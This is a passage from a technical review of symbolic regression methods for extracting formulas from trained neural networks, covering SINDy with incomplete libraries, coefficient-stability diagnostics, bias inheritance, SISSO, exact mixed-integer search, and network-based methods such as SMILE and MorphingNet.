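| The network | – | – | 2 |

A solver asked for the best two-term formula would return either the parabola or the quartic with an optimality gap of zero, and its certificate would not show that the other fits equally well. Random inputs break the tie, but each formula still fits better in about half of all samples, regardless of sample size. The two formulas never differ by more than 0.25 between −1 and 1, but at x = 2 they differ by about 16, and neither is close to the network's output. Adding the third term improves the fit on the sample, but the resulting formula gives a negative value at x = 2, where the network's output is positive.

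Refitting the parabola between −2 and 2 gives 3/8 + (15/32)x². The constant has doubled, the other coefficient has halved, and R² is still 0.9375. |x| has the same shape at every scale, so a parabola fits it equally well on any range centred on zero, but the coefficients depend on the range. The new parabola gives 2.25 at x = 2, close to the true value of 2, but 7.88 at x = 4, where the true value is 4.

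If the analyst adds |x| to the library, exact selection returns that single term with a coefficient of 1 and no error on any range.

### Coefficients that change with the sample

The change in the parabola's coefficients is an instance of a general result. Buja, Berk and colleagues (2014), in *Models as Approximations I*, consider a least-squares fit with a fixed set of terms. They show that the coefficients depend on how the inputs are distributed if and only if no choice of coefficients reproduces the underlying function exactly. The result doesn't depend on noise. Two samples of exact values from a curve give two different straight lines, while two samples from a line give the same one. (Two particular samples of a curve can agree by accident, so stable coefficients on a couple of samples prove little.)

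*Models as Approximations II* (2016) turns this into a diagnostic. The analyst refits the formula several times, each time giving more weight to inputs near a different value of one variable, and plots that variable's coefficient. A flat line is consistent with the formula having the right form. In data on homelessness in 505 districts of Los Angeles, the coefficient for the percentage of minority residents was negative where that percentage was low and positive where it was high. An ordinary fit gave a single coefficient of 0.123, a compromise between the two.

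The same diagnostic works on the |x| network. A straight line fitted to inputs near −1 has a slope of −1, and one fitted near 1 has a slope of 1. With a network, the analyst can also draw a new sample for each range instead of reweighting an old one.

The diagnostic depends on the inputs covering a wide enough range. Buja and colleagues point out that a wrong form is hard to detect over a narrow range, because approximations work better there. An analyst who sampled the |x| network only at positive inputs would get the formula x, with stable coefficients and an R² of 1, but at x = −1 this formula gives −1 and the network gives 1. Li and colleagues also warn that measurements from a limited range of starting conditions can lead SINDy to the wrong equations. They suggest coefficient stability as one way to choose between models when data are scarce.

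### Slow improvement and patterned errors

When the library contains the right functions, the error drops to almost nothing once the formula has enough terms. When a polynomial library is used to fit |x|, the error keeps shrinking but never reaches zero. The root-mean-square error is 0.072 with two terms and 0.036 with three. Adding x⁶ to the library lowers it to 0.023, then adding x⁸ lowers it to 0.016 and x¹⁰ to 0.012. *Multi-Fidelity SINDy* (2026) describes enriching a polynomial library until the model is accurate as a common strategy. For |x|, each extension looks like progress, but meeting a strict tolerance takes a very long polynomial.

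de Silva and colleagues describe what this tends to look like in practice. When the true function isn't a sparse combination of the library, many terms are active, often with weights of vastly different sizes, and the error is still poor. The best formula for |x| with powers up to x¹⁰ fits this description apart from its modest error. It uses all six even powers, counting the constant, with coefficients that range in size from 0.06 to 24.5. The two largest, on x⁶ and x⁸, have opposite signs and cancel over much of the range.

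However, the error can fall quickly as terms are added even when the library lacks the right function. A library of polynomial terms contains no cosine, yet between −1 and 1 it fits cos x with an error of 0.003 using the terms 1 and x², and 0.00003 after x⁴ is added. The mismatch is easier to see in the coefficients. Refitting the three terms between −2 and 2 changes the coefficient of x⁴ from 0.0398 to 0.0346, whereas it would have stayed the same for a true quartic.

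Whether improvement is slow also depends on which functions the library offers. *Neural networks and rational functions* (2017) uses a classical result that ratios of polynomials can approximate |x| to within ε with a degree that grows only like the square of ln(1/ε). The degree of an ordinary polynomial has to grow like 1/ε. Reducing the error from 0.001 to 0.000001 therefore multiplies the degree of the polynomial by 1,000 but the bound for ratios by only 4. The kink in |x| is much harder to approximate with polynomials than with their ratios, so the same network could look simple or complicated depending on the library.

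The remaining errors can show what is missing. Ebers, Steele and Kutz (2023), in *Discrepancy Modeling Framework*, treat the mismatch between a model and measurements as a mixture of missing physics and measurement error, and they look for structure in it that random noise would not produce. One of their examples is the discrepancy between Newton's law of gravitation and the planets' observed motion, which eventually led to general relativity.

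When a network's output has no noise, all of the mismatch between it and the formula is structure that an analyst might recognise. For the |x| network and the parabola, the difference (network minus parabola) is −0.19 at zero, rises to 0.08 near ±0.53 and falls to −0.13 at ±1, with a sharp corner at zero. No polynomial can remove that corner, because the slope of |x| jumps from −1 to 1 at zero and a polynomial's slope never jumps. An analyst who saw the same corner after every added power would have good reason to try |x| or a ReLU.

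The errors are harder to plot when there are many inputs. Buja and colleagues also warn, citing earlier theory, that in models with many terms the leftover errors tend to look consistent with the model's assumptions, even when the model is wrong.

### Correlated functions and badly trained networks

Each of these signs can have another cause. The library may contain the right functions along with others that are nearly indistinguishable from them, or the network may have learned the target law badly. In the second case, the library lacks the network's function but may still contain the law.

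| Warning sign | Can correlated functions cause it? | Can a badly trained network cause it? |
|---|---|---|
| Coefficients change with the sampling range | Yes, by magnifying a tiny mismatch | Yes |
| Error falls slowly as terms are added | No, if selection is exact | Yes |
| Leftover errors have a clear pattern | No, if selection is exact | Yes |
| Tied formulas disagree outside the range | Yes | Yes |

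If the chosen terms can match the network exactly, correlation between them does not change the coefficients of a noiseless fit, apart from rounding. Correlation can only magnify a mismatch that already exists, as in the earlier example where an error of half a per cent turned x into 2x − sin x. The size of the error helps to distinguish correlation from a missing function. On a narrow range, x and sin x tie because both fit almost perfectly. The parabola and the quartic tie with a root-mean-square error of 0.072, about a quarter of the standard deviation of the network's output, so at least one needed function is probably missing.

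For a tie of either kind, the analyst can collect all the near-optimal formulas with a method such as Liu and Lodi's. The analyst then finds an input where the formulas disagree and runs the network there. At x = 2, the network returns 2, which rules out both the parabola and the quartic. This works for finding the network's function, but if the input lies outside the training data, the network's output may not reflect the law.

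A badly trained network can produce all four signs. For the circuit network, the best one-term coefficient changed with the sampled voltages, even though the library contained V, the only function in the law.

Exact selection allows a stricter test. If the law has k terms, all in the library, then it is one of the formulas that exact selection compares, and its distance from the network is the network's own error. The best k-term formula must be at least as close to the network. So if exact selection without a ridge penalty leaves a gap larger than the network's error, the law is not a k-term formula from the library.

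For the circuit, the best one-term formula is 0.056 from the network, which is less than the network's error of 0.091, so a one-term law remains possible. For a network that matches |x| to within 0.01, the best two-term polynomial misses by 0.072, so no two-term law from that library can be correct.

The analyst can estimate the network's error from held-out measurements, provided the inputs are distributed as in the fit and both samples are large. Noise in the measurements makes the network's error look larger, which only makes the test less likely to reject the library. The test also works if the solver runs out of time, because the solver's lower bound on the gap is enough. A heuristic can't show that the library lacks the right function, since it may have missed a closer formula. Passing the test doesn't show that the library contains the right function, because a poor network passes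 easily.

Retraining the network from a different random start is a less demanding check. If the pattern of leftover errors changes from one network to the next, training probably caused it. Otherwise, the likely cause is the library or a fault that all the networks learned from the same data.

### Selecting from an incomplete library

Most comparisons of selection methods include every true term in the library. O'Brien (2024) left some out in *Sparse Identification of Nonlinear Dynamics in the Presence of Library and System Uncertainty*. He simulated five systems with known equations, gave SINDy only part of the necessary library, and in some cases added variables made of random noise. His alternative, Augmented SINDy, made up for the missing terms with functions learned by sparse coding, which builds a set of basic patterns and reproduces the data by combining a few at a time. It also used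 causal discovery methods to exclude irrelevant variables.

The table shows the share of library functions that each method handled correctly, by selecting those in the true equations and leaving out the others. Ranges cover several versions of each experiment.

| System | SINDy, incomplete library | Augmented SINDy, learned functions added |
|---|---|---|
| Lorenz system | 0.54–0.65 | 0.88–1.00 |
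| Economic growth | 0.15–0.55 | 0.85–0.90 |
| Nerve cell | 0.54–0.71 | 0.75–0.96 |
| Epidemic | 0.55 | 0.90 |
| Pendulum | 0.55 | 0.90 |

The gap is large, but it is hard to say how much of it comes from the missing functions. SINDy could not select functions that its library lacked, so a low score may partly reflect the design of the experiment. Augmented SINDy also differed from SINDy in both its learned functions and its treatment of noise variables. The reporting has problems too. The printed formula for the score counts mistakes, although O'Brien treats high values as good, and the results for the epidemic and the pendulum are identical.

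O'Brien's other experiments suggest a simple check. He added two variables of random numbers to real data on lynx and hare populations. Ordinary SINDy included these variables in the equations, and when the random numbers had the same mean and spread as the populations, it included on average 13 to 26 per cent of the possible false links. An analyst can add a similar decoy to the library for a network. If the selection method picks the decoy, the genuine functions not yet chosen explain less of the leftover error than random numbers do by chance, so the library probably has no useful functions left.

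### Errors that pass from the network to the formula

A library can also look inadequate when the larger problem is the network. Liang, Tao and Liu (2026), in *Bias Inheritance in Neural-Symbolic Discovery of Constitutive Closures Under Function-Class Mismatch*, measured the two kinds of error separately. They simulated reaction–diffusion systems, in which a quantity u, such as the concentration of a chemical, spreads along a line and also grows or decays in place:

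∂u/∂t = ∂/∂x (D(u) · ∂u/∂x) + R(u).

They assumed the analyst knows this equation but not the diffusion law D(u) or the reaction law R(u). The polynomial library had powers up to u² for diffusion and u³ for reaction, which matched two of the systems but not the third.

| System | D(u) | R(u) | In the polynomial library? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.01 + 0.05u | u(1 − u) | Yes |
| B | 0.01 + 0.03u² | u − 1.5u² + 0.5u³ | Yes |
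| Exp | 0.01 + 0.035(1 − e⁻²·⁵ᵘ) | u(1.1e⁻¹·⁴ᵘ − 0.22) | No |

Their method has three stages:

1. They trained a small network with one branch for D and one for R on eight simulated runs. Much of the training signal came from the equation in weak form, which means multiplied by smooth test functions and integrated over x. This avoids differentiating the data twice.
2. They sampled the two learned curves and fitted formulas from a short list of families: polynomials, ratios of polynomials, exponentials and curves that level off. They kept the simplest formula whose squared error was within about 5 per cent of the best.
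3. They put the formulas back into the equation and simulated runs from new starting conditions.

For comparison, they fitted polynomials to the data without using a network, once with derivatives estimated at each point and once in weak form. The table gives relative errors on noise-free data, averaged over three repetitions.

| System | Method | Diffusion law | Reaction law | New runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
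| A | Pointwise polynomial | 0.04% | 0.2% | 0.002% |
| A | Weak-form polynomial | 0.8% | 3.1% | 0.08% |
| A | Network | 6.9% | 31.3% | 0.48% |
| A | Formula from network | 6.9% | 31.3% | 0.47% |
| B | Pointwise polynomial | 0.04% | 0.3% | 0.002% |
| B | Weak-form polynomial | 0.8% | 3.7% | 0.10% |
| B | Network | 10.0% | 20.5% | 0.39% |
| B | Formula from network | 10.0% | 20.4% | 0.37% |
| Exp | Pointwise polynomial | 4.6% | 42.7% | 0.31% |
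| Exp | Weak-form polynomial | 5.2% | 8.7% | 0.27% |
| Exp | Network | 4.8% | 44.0% | 0.32% |
| Exp | Formula from network | 4.8% | 44.0% | 0.32% |

When the library matched, fitting polynomials directly was far better than going through a network, even though the network included polynomials of the same degrees. Liang and colleagues say in their abstract that a network provides necessary flexibility under mismatch. But for the mismatched system, as they acknowledge in their results, the weak-form polynomial had a fifth of the network's reaction error and predicted new runs slightly better. The mismatch was also mild. For u between 0 and 1, some cubic matches the true reaction law to within about 2 per cent of its typical size, so the network's flexibility could bring little improvement.

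The last column shows how little a good prediction can reveal. A reaction law that was wrong by 44 per cent predicted new runs to within a third of a per cent, probably because the runs lasted only 0.1 time units and gave the reaction little time to act. In another experiment, Liang and colleagues narrowed the range of starting conditions. The weak-form error on the training data fell to between a twentieth and a fiftieth of its value for the wide range, and predictions of new runs also improved, but the recovered laws were substantially worse. (They caution that part of the fall in error only reflects the smaller signals.)

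To measure how errors carry over from the network to the formula, they divided the formula's error against the true law by the network's error against it, and called the result the bias inheritance ratio. A ratio of 1 means the two errors are equal, and a ratio near 0 would mean the formula's error is much smaller than the network's. Each cell in the table below gives the value for diffusion and then for reaction. "Thinned" means they kept every second point in space and time.

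| System and data | Network's error | Formula's distance from network | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, clean | 6.9%, 31.3% | 0.46%, 0.65% | 0.989, 1.000 |
| A, 5% noise | 87%, 236% | 0.05%, 4.2% | 1.000, 1.002 |
| A, thinned | 5.0%, 37.9% | 1.5%, 0.37% | 0.924, 1.000 |
| B, clean | 10.0%, 20.5% | 0.44%, 2.4% | 0.999, 0.994 |
| B, 5% noise | 85%, 325% | 0.05%, 7.4% | 1.000, 1.007 |
| B, thinned | 8.2%, 27.3% | 0.57%, 1.9% | 0.997, 0.998 |
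| Exp, clean | 4.8%, 44.0% | 0.11%, 0.02% | 0.999, 1.000 |
| Exp, 5% noise | 84%, 470% | 0.05%, 1.9% | 1.000, 0.999 |
| Exp, thinned | 7.2%, 47.6% | 0.23%, 0.02% | 0.999, 1.000 |

They explain the ratios with another form of the triangle inequality used earlier:

| ‖f* − f̂‖ − ‖f* − g‖ | ≤ ‖f̂ − g‖.

If the network differs from the law by 0.10 and the formula is within 0.02 of the network, the formula's error is between 0.08 and 0.12. The error is as low as 0.08 only if the formula differs from the network by the full 0.02 in the direction of the law.

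A close fit between a formula and the network therefore brings the ratio close to 1 as a matter of arithmetic, so the ratios near 1 are less informative than they may seem. For the reaction law in the clean mismatched system, the inequality alone guarantees that the ratio is within about 0.1 per cent of 1. The experiments do show that short formulas could match these learned curves closely in every setting.

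Liang and colleagues also tested whether their short list of families was the cause by using PySR for the second stage on the mismatched system. PySR's formulas were roughly three to six times as complex, but the ratios stayed between 0.996 and 1.000. A wider search can't correct the network's mistakes if it selects formulas for how well they match the network.

Most of the error came from training. Adding 1 per cent noise to the data raised the network's diffusion error from 5–10 per cent to 40–48 per cent, and its reaction error to more than 100 per cent in all three systems. On the clean mismatched system, removing one part of the training objective cut the reaction error from 44 to 25 per cent, though it made the diffusion law worse. No change to the list of formulas had as large an effect. All the data were simulated, and all the systems were one-dimensional except for a small two-dimensional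 check with similar ratios.

### Reasons to use a small library anyway

The inequality leaves room for a formula to improve on the network when it fits the network less closely, and a well-chosen small library can make use of that. Suppose the formula's terms include all the functions in the law, and least squares sets the coefficients. The leftover difference between network and formula is then uncorrelated with every term, and Pythagoras' theorem gives

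(formula's error)² = (network's error)² − (distance between them)².

With 0.10 and 0.02, the formula's error is 0.098, a negligible improvement. The circuit's one-term formula has an error of 0.072, compared with the network's 0.091, because restricting the formula to one term removed part of what the network had learned wrongly. If the chosen terms don't include the law's functions, the equation no longer holds and the formula may be less accurate than the network.

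Even a library that lacks the right function can produce a useful formula. The weak-form polynomial for the mismatched system had the wrong form, yet it predicted new runs better than the other methods did. The parabola is within 0.19 of |x| everywhere between −1 and 1, which may be close enough for some purposes. Such a formula should be reported with the range of inputs it covers and its largest error over that range, because readers can't see either from the coefficients.

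A small library can also test whether a simple form is enough, which a large one can't. Liang and colleagues defend their short list as "a feature, not a bug" because they wanted to know whether a compact formula could replace the learned curve without changing how the system behaved. Searching through arbitrary formulas would have made the answer less clear. A negative result is also informative if selection is exact. Exact selection of three terms left a root-mean-square error of 0.036, so no three-term polynomial up to x⁴ comes closer to |x| over that range.

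A larger library brings back ill-conditioning, as *Sparse identification of nonlinear dynamics with library optimization mechanism* (2025) also warns, and it may still lack the right function. Functions of functions are especially awkward, as *SINDy-KANs* (2026) points out. Its example of a function for a network to learn is sin(x + y²). This equals sin x · cos y² + cos x · sin y², so a library can express it in two terms, but only if it already contains both products.

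A formula from a small library is most likely to mislead someone who treats its terms as parts of a mechanism. In the quartic for |x|, the term −(21/16)x⁴ doesn't correspond to anything in the network, which has two straight pieces and a corner.

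## Extending the library or searching without one

When the leftover errors have a shape the analyst recognises, such as the corner in |x|, the simplest remedy is to add that function to the library and select again. Otherwise, the analyst needs a method that can produce functions outside the original list. These methods range from adjusting constants inside the listed functions to training networks that need no list. The freer methods can express more, but optimality proofs cover less of what they do or don't exist.

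### Adjusting the constants inside library functions

*Sparse identification of nonlinear dynamics with library optimization mechanism* describes a method that keeps the form of each library function but adjusts the constants inside it. For each choice of constants, an inner search builds the library and selects a sparse formula. An outer search uses that formula to predict a system's behaviour over many time steps, feeding each prediction back in as the next input, and changes the constants to reduce the error. For a network that doesn't model change over time, the outer search could use the error on sampled inputs instead.

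In the ALAMO example, two entries of the form exp(−at) could match the law's exp(−0.42t) and exp(−0.97t), provided the search found both decay rates.

The search can fail by settling in a local minimum of the error that isn't the best fit. Suppose a network computes sin 5x for x between 0 and 10, and the library holds sin ωx and cos ωx with ω adjustable. A search that adjusts ω in small steps finds 5 only if it starts within about 0.6 of that value. If it starts at 5.7, it settles near 5.9, where the best formula explains only about 5 per cent of the variation. About ten starting values would still be enough to cover all frequencies up to 10, whereas a fixed grid needed about 10,000 functions for the same range.

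An exact inner search proves that its formula is the best for a given setting of the constants, but the proof doesn't cover settings that the outer search never tried.

### Generating a library by combining functions

SISSO, which Yao and colleagues used on the parts of their network, builds its own library. The analyst supplies the inputs and a set of operators, such as +, × and exp. The program applies the operators to the inputs, then to the results, and so on (*SISSO*, 2017). It can skip combinations with mismatched units, such as a length plus a mass.

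The library grows very quickly. With ten inputs and the four arithmetic operators, one round gives 235 functions, two give about 138,000, and three give about 47 billion, counting duplicates. *A high-performance and portable implementation of the SISSO method* (2025) puts the typical size at billions or trillions of functions.

Nobody can test every pair of functions in a library that large. According to *Descriptor Non-Uniqueness in Symbolic Regression* (2026), SISSO therefore alternates between screening and fitting:

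1. It ranks every function by how strongly it correlates with the target and keeps the best few.
2. It finds the best one-term formula among these and computes the leftover error.
3. It ranks every function again, this time against the leftover error, and adds the best few to those it has kept.
4. It tests every two-term formula built from the kept functions, and repeats the process for longer formulas.

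*Machine-learning octet AB-type binary compounds across chemical space with domain knowledge* (2026) allowed two rounds of operators, kept 100 functions at each screening and stopped at three terms, so the final step compares only about 4.5 million sets of three functions.

SISSO can find products, ratios and nested functions that nobody listed. But its basic version doesn't put adjustable constants inside functions, so its candidates still don't include exp(−0.42t).

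Screening also weakens the guarantee. The one-term formula is still the best in the whole library, but a longer formula is only the best that can be built from the functions kept by screening. In the earlier example with functions a, b and c, the best single function was c, but the best pair was a + b. If the program keeps one function per screening, it keeps c and then either a or b, so it can't form a + b. If it keeps two per screening, it keeps all three functions and finds the right pair.

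A library this large can also fit a small sample by chance. Among 47 billion unrelated random functions, the best would have a correlation of about 0.6 with any target on 100 samples, but only about 0.07 on 10,000. An analyst studying a network can easily draw the larger sample, but one working from measurements often can't. For small samples, *Boosting SISSO Performance on Small Sample Datasets by Using Random Forests Prescreening* (2024) instead discards unpromising inputs before generating the library.

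### Families in which one function turns into another

Sines, exponentials and logarithms are separate entries in a library, but all belong to a larger family called Meijer G-functions, which Alaa and van der Schaar used in 2019 to explain trained models. According to *Interpretability and Explainability* (2020), their method fits a "symbolic metamodel" to a model's inputs and outputs by gradient descent instead of searching through separate expressions. Like a KAN, a metamodel consists of one-variable functions and addition.

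*Global and Local Interpretation of black-box Machine Learning models* (2021) gives the general definition, an integral in the complex plane containing gamma functions, which extend factorials to fractions (Γ(n + 1) = n! for whole n). One small part of the family shows how it works:

h(x) = 1/Γ(1 − b) − (x²/4)/(1! Γ(2 − b)) + (x²/4)²/(2! Γ(3 − b)) − …

When b is ½, this is cos x divided by √π. When b is 0, it is the Bessel function J₀, which describes the vibrations of a drum. Gradient descent can move from one to the other by changing b, whereas a library method would need both functions on its list.

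But most values of b give a function without a familiar name. If the search ends at b = 0.23, the analyst has an accurate formula that few people can read, and rounding b to get a named function makes the fit worse. Gradient descent can also stop at a local minimum, and it doesn't prove that its result is the best. The analyst still has to choose in advance the four whole numbers that set how many gamma functions the integral contains, because gradient descent can't change them gradually.

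### Exact search over whole expressions

Mixed-integer optimisation can also choose the structure of the formula. It represents the formula as an expression tree, with each operator above the expressions it acts on. The tree for √(x + y²) has √ at the top and + below it. Below the + are x and a squaring operator, and y is below the squaring operator.

Cozad and Sahinidis, who also worked on ALAMO, wrote the choice of tree as a mixed-integer problem. Austel, Dash and colleagues (2017), in *Globally Optimal Symbolic Regression*, set up a similar problem as follows:

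1. The analyst fixes the largest tree allowed. A tree with three levels below the top has 15 positions.
2. Each position has a switch for every operator, a switch for every input and one for a constant. Exactly one of these switches is 1 if the position is in use, and all are 0 if it isn't.
3. Constraints make the tree valid. If a position holds +, both positions below it must be in use. If it holds √, one must be, and if it holds an input or a constant, neither can be.
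4. For every sample, further constraints compute the value at each position from the values below it. The value at the top is the formula's prediction.
5. The solver looks for the tree with the fewest positions in use whose error is within a tolerance.

The solver uses branch and bound, and *Symbolic Regression using Mixed-Integer Nonlinear Optimization* (2020) emphasises that this avoids testing every expression. If the solver finishes, it proves that no shorter formula within the size limit meets the tolerance. This proof covers nested functions and inner constants, and selection from a fixed library can't offer a proof that does. It applies only to the permitted operators, tree size and limits on the constants.

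The problems solved this way have been small. Austel and colleagues looked for Kepler's law in data on planets, using addition, multiplication, square roots and cube roots in trees of up to 15 positions. They ran 18 versions of the problem with different data and tolerances. The solver proved 16 of the results optimal, taking 50 minutes on average, and reached the six-hour limit on the other two. At a 2 per cent tolerance, it returned the correct form on all three datasets. In that form, the size of the orbit is the cube root of the product of a constant, the star's mass and the square of the period. At 5 per cent, it returned a shorter formula without the mass on one dataset.

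They also tried to find the law of a pendulum from ten measurements. The solver finished in two minutes on average and usually found the right form when the tolerance was 1 per cent. At 0.5 per cent, it returned overly complicated formulas for two of the four datasets, because measurement error put the correct formula outside the tolerance.

Kim, Leyffer and Balaprakash (2021), in *Learning Symbolic Expressions*, explain why larger trees are difficult. With B operators that take two inputs, d variables and D levels below the top, there are more than (Bd)^(2^D)/B trees. For four operators and three variables, this bound is about 100 million at D = 3 and 5 × 10¹⁶ at D = 4. Finding the best constants is a non-convex problem even for a fixed tree. Kim and colleagues add constraints that remove duplicate trees and tighten the solver's lower bounds. They also propose a heuristic that builds the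 tree in stages but gives up the guarantee.

Large samples are also a burden when searching over expression trees. Selecting from a library requires only a table of sums, whatever the sample size, but with a tree every sample adds a new value for each position, so 10,000 samples and 15 positions give 150,000 values. An analyst fitting a tree to a network would therefore want to use a few carefully chosen inputs and keep the rest for testing.

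### The operators available to free search

Free search programs such as PySR give up the proof so that they can search larger expressions. But their list of operators is still fixed, so they can only approximate a formula that requires an operator not on the list.

Gao, Yi and Sun (2026), in *MorphingNet*, describe two examples from earlier work. In the first, the exact solution of an equation for pipe friction contains a special function called Lambert W, and a search without that function returned approximations made of logarithms. In the other, a transformer trained to propose formulas was given data from a Bessel function and returned the simpler formula that the function approaches for large inputs.

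Standard benchmarks mostly hide this problem. Gao and colleagues point out that SRBench, a widely used set of symbolic regression tests, gives every method the operators it needs for the problems with known answers. High scores on those problems therefore don't show how a method would handle a network whose function needs an operator the method wasn't given.

### Training a network that is itself a formula

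Another approach is to build a network from units that compute named functions, such as a sine or a square, and train it by gradient descent. Removing most of the connections leaves a network small enough to write as a short formula. As with the KAN methods, the result comes with no certificate, and a different random start can give a different formula.

Jacobson, Iyer and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretable neural equation learning for high-dimensional materials data*, present a method of this kind called nn-EQL. The user chooses the functions. The program trains a large network, removes the connections that contribute least, retrains the rest and repeats, which gives a series of shorter and shorter formulas. (As printed, the contribution score averages a unit's output before taking the absolute value. A sine whose positive and negative values cancel would then score zero, however useful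 it was.)

Jacobson and colleagues tested nn-EQL on 31 physics equations from the Feynman collection. Every formula it selected had an R² above 0.99 on test data, but only 19 had the correct form. They acknowledge that PySR often recovers the form more reliably on these simple problems.

Their method seems more useful when the inputs have no obvious meaning. In one experiment, the input was a 28 × 28 image of a material and the target was the energy stored when the material deforms. The table gives the accuracy of formulas that use different variables.

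| Variables in the formula | Search method | R² on test data |
|---|---|---|
| The 784 pixels | PySR | 0.434 |
| Four numbers from a network trained to reproduce the image | PySR | 0.107 |
| Four numbers from a network trained to predict the energy | PySR | 0.958 |
| Numbers from a network trained together with the formula | nn-EQL | 0.944 |

PySR did as well as nn-EQL once it had suitable variables, so the improvement came mainly from the variables. This is relevant to language models because Tan and colleagues compressed Qwen's inputs without considering how those inputs affected the output. Variables chosen for their effect on the output might allow better formulas. But in Jacobson and colleagues' experiment, a neural network still computed the variables, and the formula does not explain how.

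LIES uses the same four functions for every problem: logarithm, identity, exponential and sine. In *Sparse Interpretable Deep Learning with LIES Networks for Symbolic Regression*, Montazerin, Al Aawar and colleagues (2025) tested it on 61 of 100 Feynman equations. They excluded equations with more than four variables and those with sines or cosines of negative inputs. LIES found the correct form of 30 of the 61 in at least one of three attempts. It multiplies two numbers by adding their logarithms, which doesn't work for negative numbers, so it has trouble with products that contain a sine.

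Its successor, SMILE, has a separate unit for multiplication. It also looks for structure in the data before training. If one variable seems to behave differently from the others, SMILE selects samples in which that variable is nearly constant, finds a formula for the other variables, and then works out how that variable enters the formula. This would be easier with a trained network, because the analyst could hold the variable exactly constant.

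Montazerin, Ortega and Srivastava (2026) compared *SMILE* with other methods on 119 Feynman equations. SMILE took 44 seconds per problem on average, while its strongest competitors needed hours. At the highest noise level, it recovered more correct formulas than any other method. On noise-free data, it ranked third, behind PySR and ParFam. The noise-free ranking matters more to someone fitting a formula to a network, although speed is still an advantage. On 57 real datasets with no known formula, SMILE's formulas were among the simplest but less accurate than those of several other methods.

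SMILE also rounds constants to simple values when this barely changes the output. It would not round the circuit network's −0.475V to the true law, −0.5V, because that would change the output at 5 volts by 0.125, and SMILE's tolerance is only 0.001.

### Learning the function first and naming it later

MorphingNet's units have no fixed function. In one version, each unit computes

P(z)/(1 + Q(z)²),

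where z is a weighted sum of the unit's inputs and P and Q are polynomials whose coefficients change during training. The denominator is never less than 1, so the formula can't divide by zero. In the other version, each unit has continuous settings that turn it from an exponential into a sine, a damped oscillation, a power or a logarithm.

The trained network is already a formula, but usually a very long one. A second stage shortens it by replacing parts with functions from a library, refitting the constants and accepting a change only if the error stays within a fixed limit. In one case, a formula with 519 constants became 0.796 exp(z₂) sin z₁, where z₁ and z₂ are weighted sums of inputs.

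On 130 SRBench problems with noise-free data, the first version reached an R² above 0.999 on 97 per cent, compared with 88 per cent for the best published method. At the highest noise level, the figures were 70 and 68 per cent. These scores measure accuracy, so a formula can meet this threshold even if its form is wrong.

In separate tests, Gao and colleagues tried to recover four kinds of known formula from data. In these formulas, u, v and w are weighted sums of a few inputs. The library contained all the functions needed for the first three kinds but lacked the two in the fourth, J₀ and the error function erf, an S-shaped curve used in statistics.

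| True formula | Recovered exactly | Median constants before shortening | Median constants after |
|---|---|---|---|
| (a + bu)/(1 + cv²) | 36 of 36 | 175 | 9 |
| Damped oscillation | 29 of 34 | 250 | 8 |
| sin u + vw | 31 of 34 | 45 | 11 |
| erf(u) + cJ₀(v) | 0 of 34 | 115 | 23 |

The formulas in the last row were still accurate, with test errors between 6 × 10⁻⁸ and 7 × 10⁻⁷. Operon, a fast search program, had an error of about 10⁻⁴ on the same data. Gao and colleagues conclude that the library determines how the result is named, not whether the method finds a structure.

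This is reasonable for predictions within the range of the data, but outside it, knowing which function the curve is matters. Gao and colleagues themselves show that a formula can match another almost perfectly on one range and differ greatly outside it. For example, adding 10⁻⁶x²⁰ to a formula changes it by at most one millionth between −1 and 1, but by more than 1 at x = 2. Someone who knows that a curve is erf knows that it levels off for large inputs, whereas a formula that approximates it accurately within the data may not level off.

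The selected function can also be wrong when the library contains the right one. The formulas fitted to five of the damped oscillations kept tanh, another S-shaped curve, where the true formula had an exponential. The resulting errors were at most 2 × 10⁻⁵.

MorphingNet therefore fits the data without a library but still uses one to recover the formula. An analyst who suspects that erf or J₀ is present can add it to the library, as Gao and colleagues suggest, or plot a unit's learned curve and try to recognise it. Otherwise, the result may describe the data well but will be written in terms of the wrong functions.

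MorphingNet was also much faster on large datasets, taking about 5 minutes on graphics processors to fit a million samples, while Operon took nearly 12 hours on an ordinary processor. This speed could be useful for fitting formulas to networks. But the tests of nn-EQL, LIES, SMILE and MorphingNet described here used formulas, simulations or measurements as the target, so they don't show how well these methods would describe a network that has learned a law imperfectly.

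### Asking a language model for candidates

A language model could suggest functions for the library based on a description of the problem, but the evidence is for a more limited role. In *Differentiable Schwarz-Coupled Solvers for Thin Boundary Layer Transport*, Viknesh and Arzani (2026) wanted to infer how much of a substance enters a fluid at each point along a wall, and wrote the unknown amount as a sum of functions. They used a language model to monitor the fit, determine when to add another group of functions, and choose starting values for the constants in that group.

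The researchers report that using a language model this way worked best when the unknown was a sum of functions rather than a separate value at every point. Choosing starting values could also help avoid false minima like the one near 5.9 in the sine example. But the researchers prepared the groups of functions beforehand, so the experiment doesn't show that a language model can supply a function that nobody had thought of.

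In the SMILE paper, Montazerin and colleagues left language-model methods out of their comparison, citing studies which found that language models often recall known equations from their training data instead of discovering them. Recall may be useful to someone looking for a physical law, but it makes success on famous equations hard to interpret. It is also risky when describing a network, because the network may not have learned the known equation. For example, a language model told that the data concern planets would probably suggest Newton's law, which the orbit transformer of Vafa and colleagues had not learned.

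An analyst can reduce this risk by using the suggestions only as library entries and using exact selection to choose the ones that best fit the network. Exact selection could still pick a familiar but wrong function, one that nearly matches the right function on the sampled inputs, so the formula needs the same tests as any other.

### Keeping a small neural remainder

The analyst can also accept that a short formula will not capture everything and write the network function as

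f̂(x) = g(x) + r(x),

where g is the formula and r is a remainder computed by a small network or a spline.

An analyst who has the original network can compute the exact remainder at any input by subtracting the formula's output from the network's. Adding the remainder back reproduces the network's output, but computing it this way requires running the network. Training a separate network to predict the remainder is worthwhile only if that network is much smaller or easier to inspect than the original.

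The same network function can also be split into a formula and a remainder in many ways. For the circuit network, the formula −0.475V leaves a remainder of 0.075V − 0.02V², and −0.5V leaves 0.1V − 0.02V². If the formula and a flexible remainder are trained together with no penalty on the remainder, both splits fit equally well. The analyst can avoid this ambiguity by fitting the formula first, then holding it fixed while training the remainder on what is left.

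In nn-EQL, the user can include tanh units, as in an ordinary neural network, for data that a compact formula can't match. Jacobson and colleagues present this as an option, but they don't compare results with and without it in their main experiments. The closest tested example described here is S2KAN, with its leftover splines.

The remainder can also show where the formula is accurate enough to use. With −0.475V, the remainder stays below about 0.07 in size up to 4.5 volts, then grows to 0.125 at 5 volts. Someone who needs an error below 0.1 could use the formula up to 4.5 volts and run the network above that.
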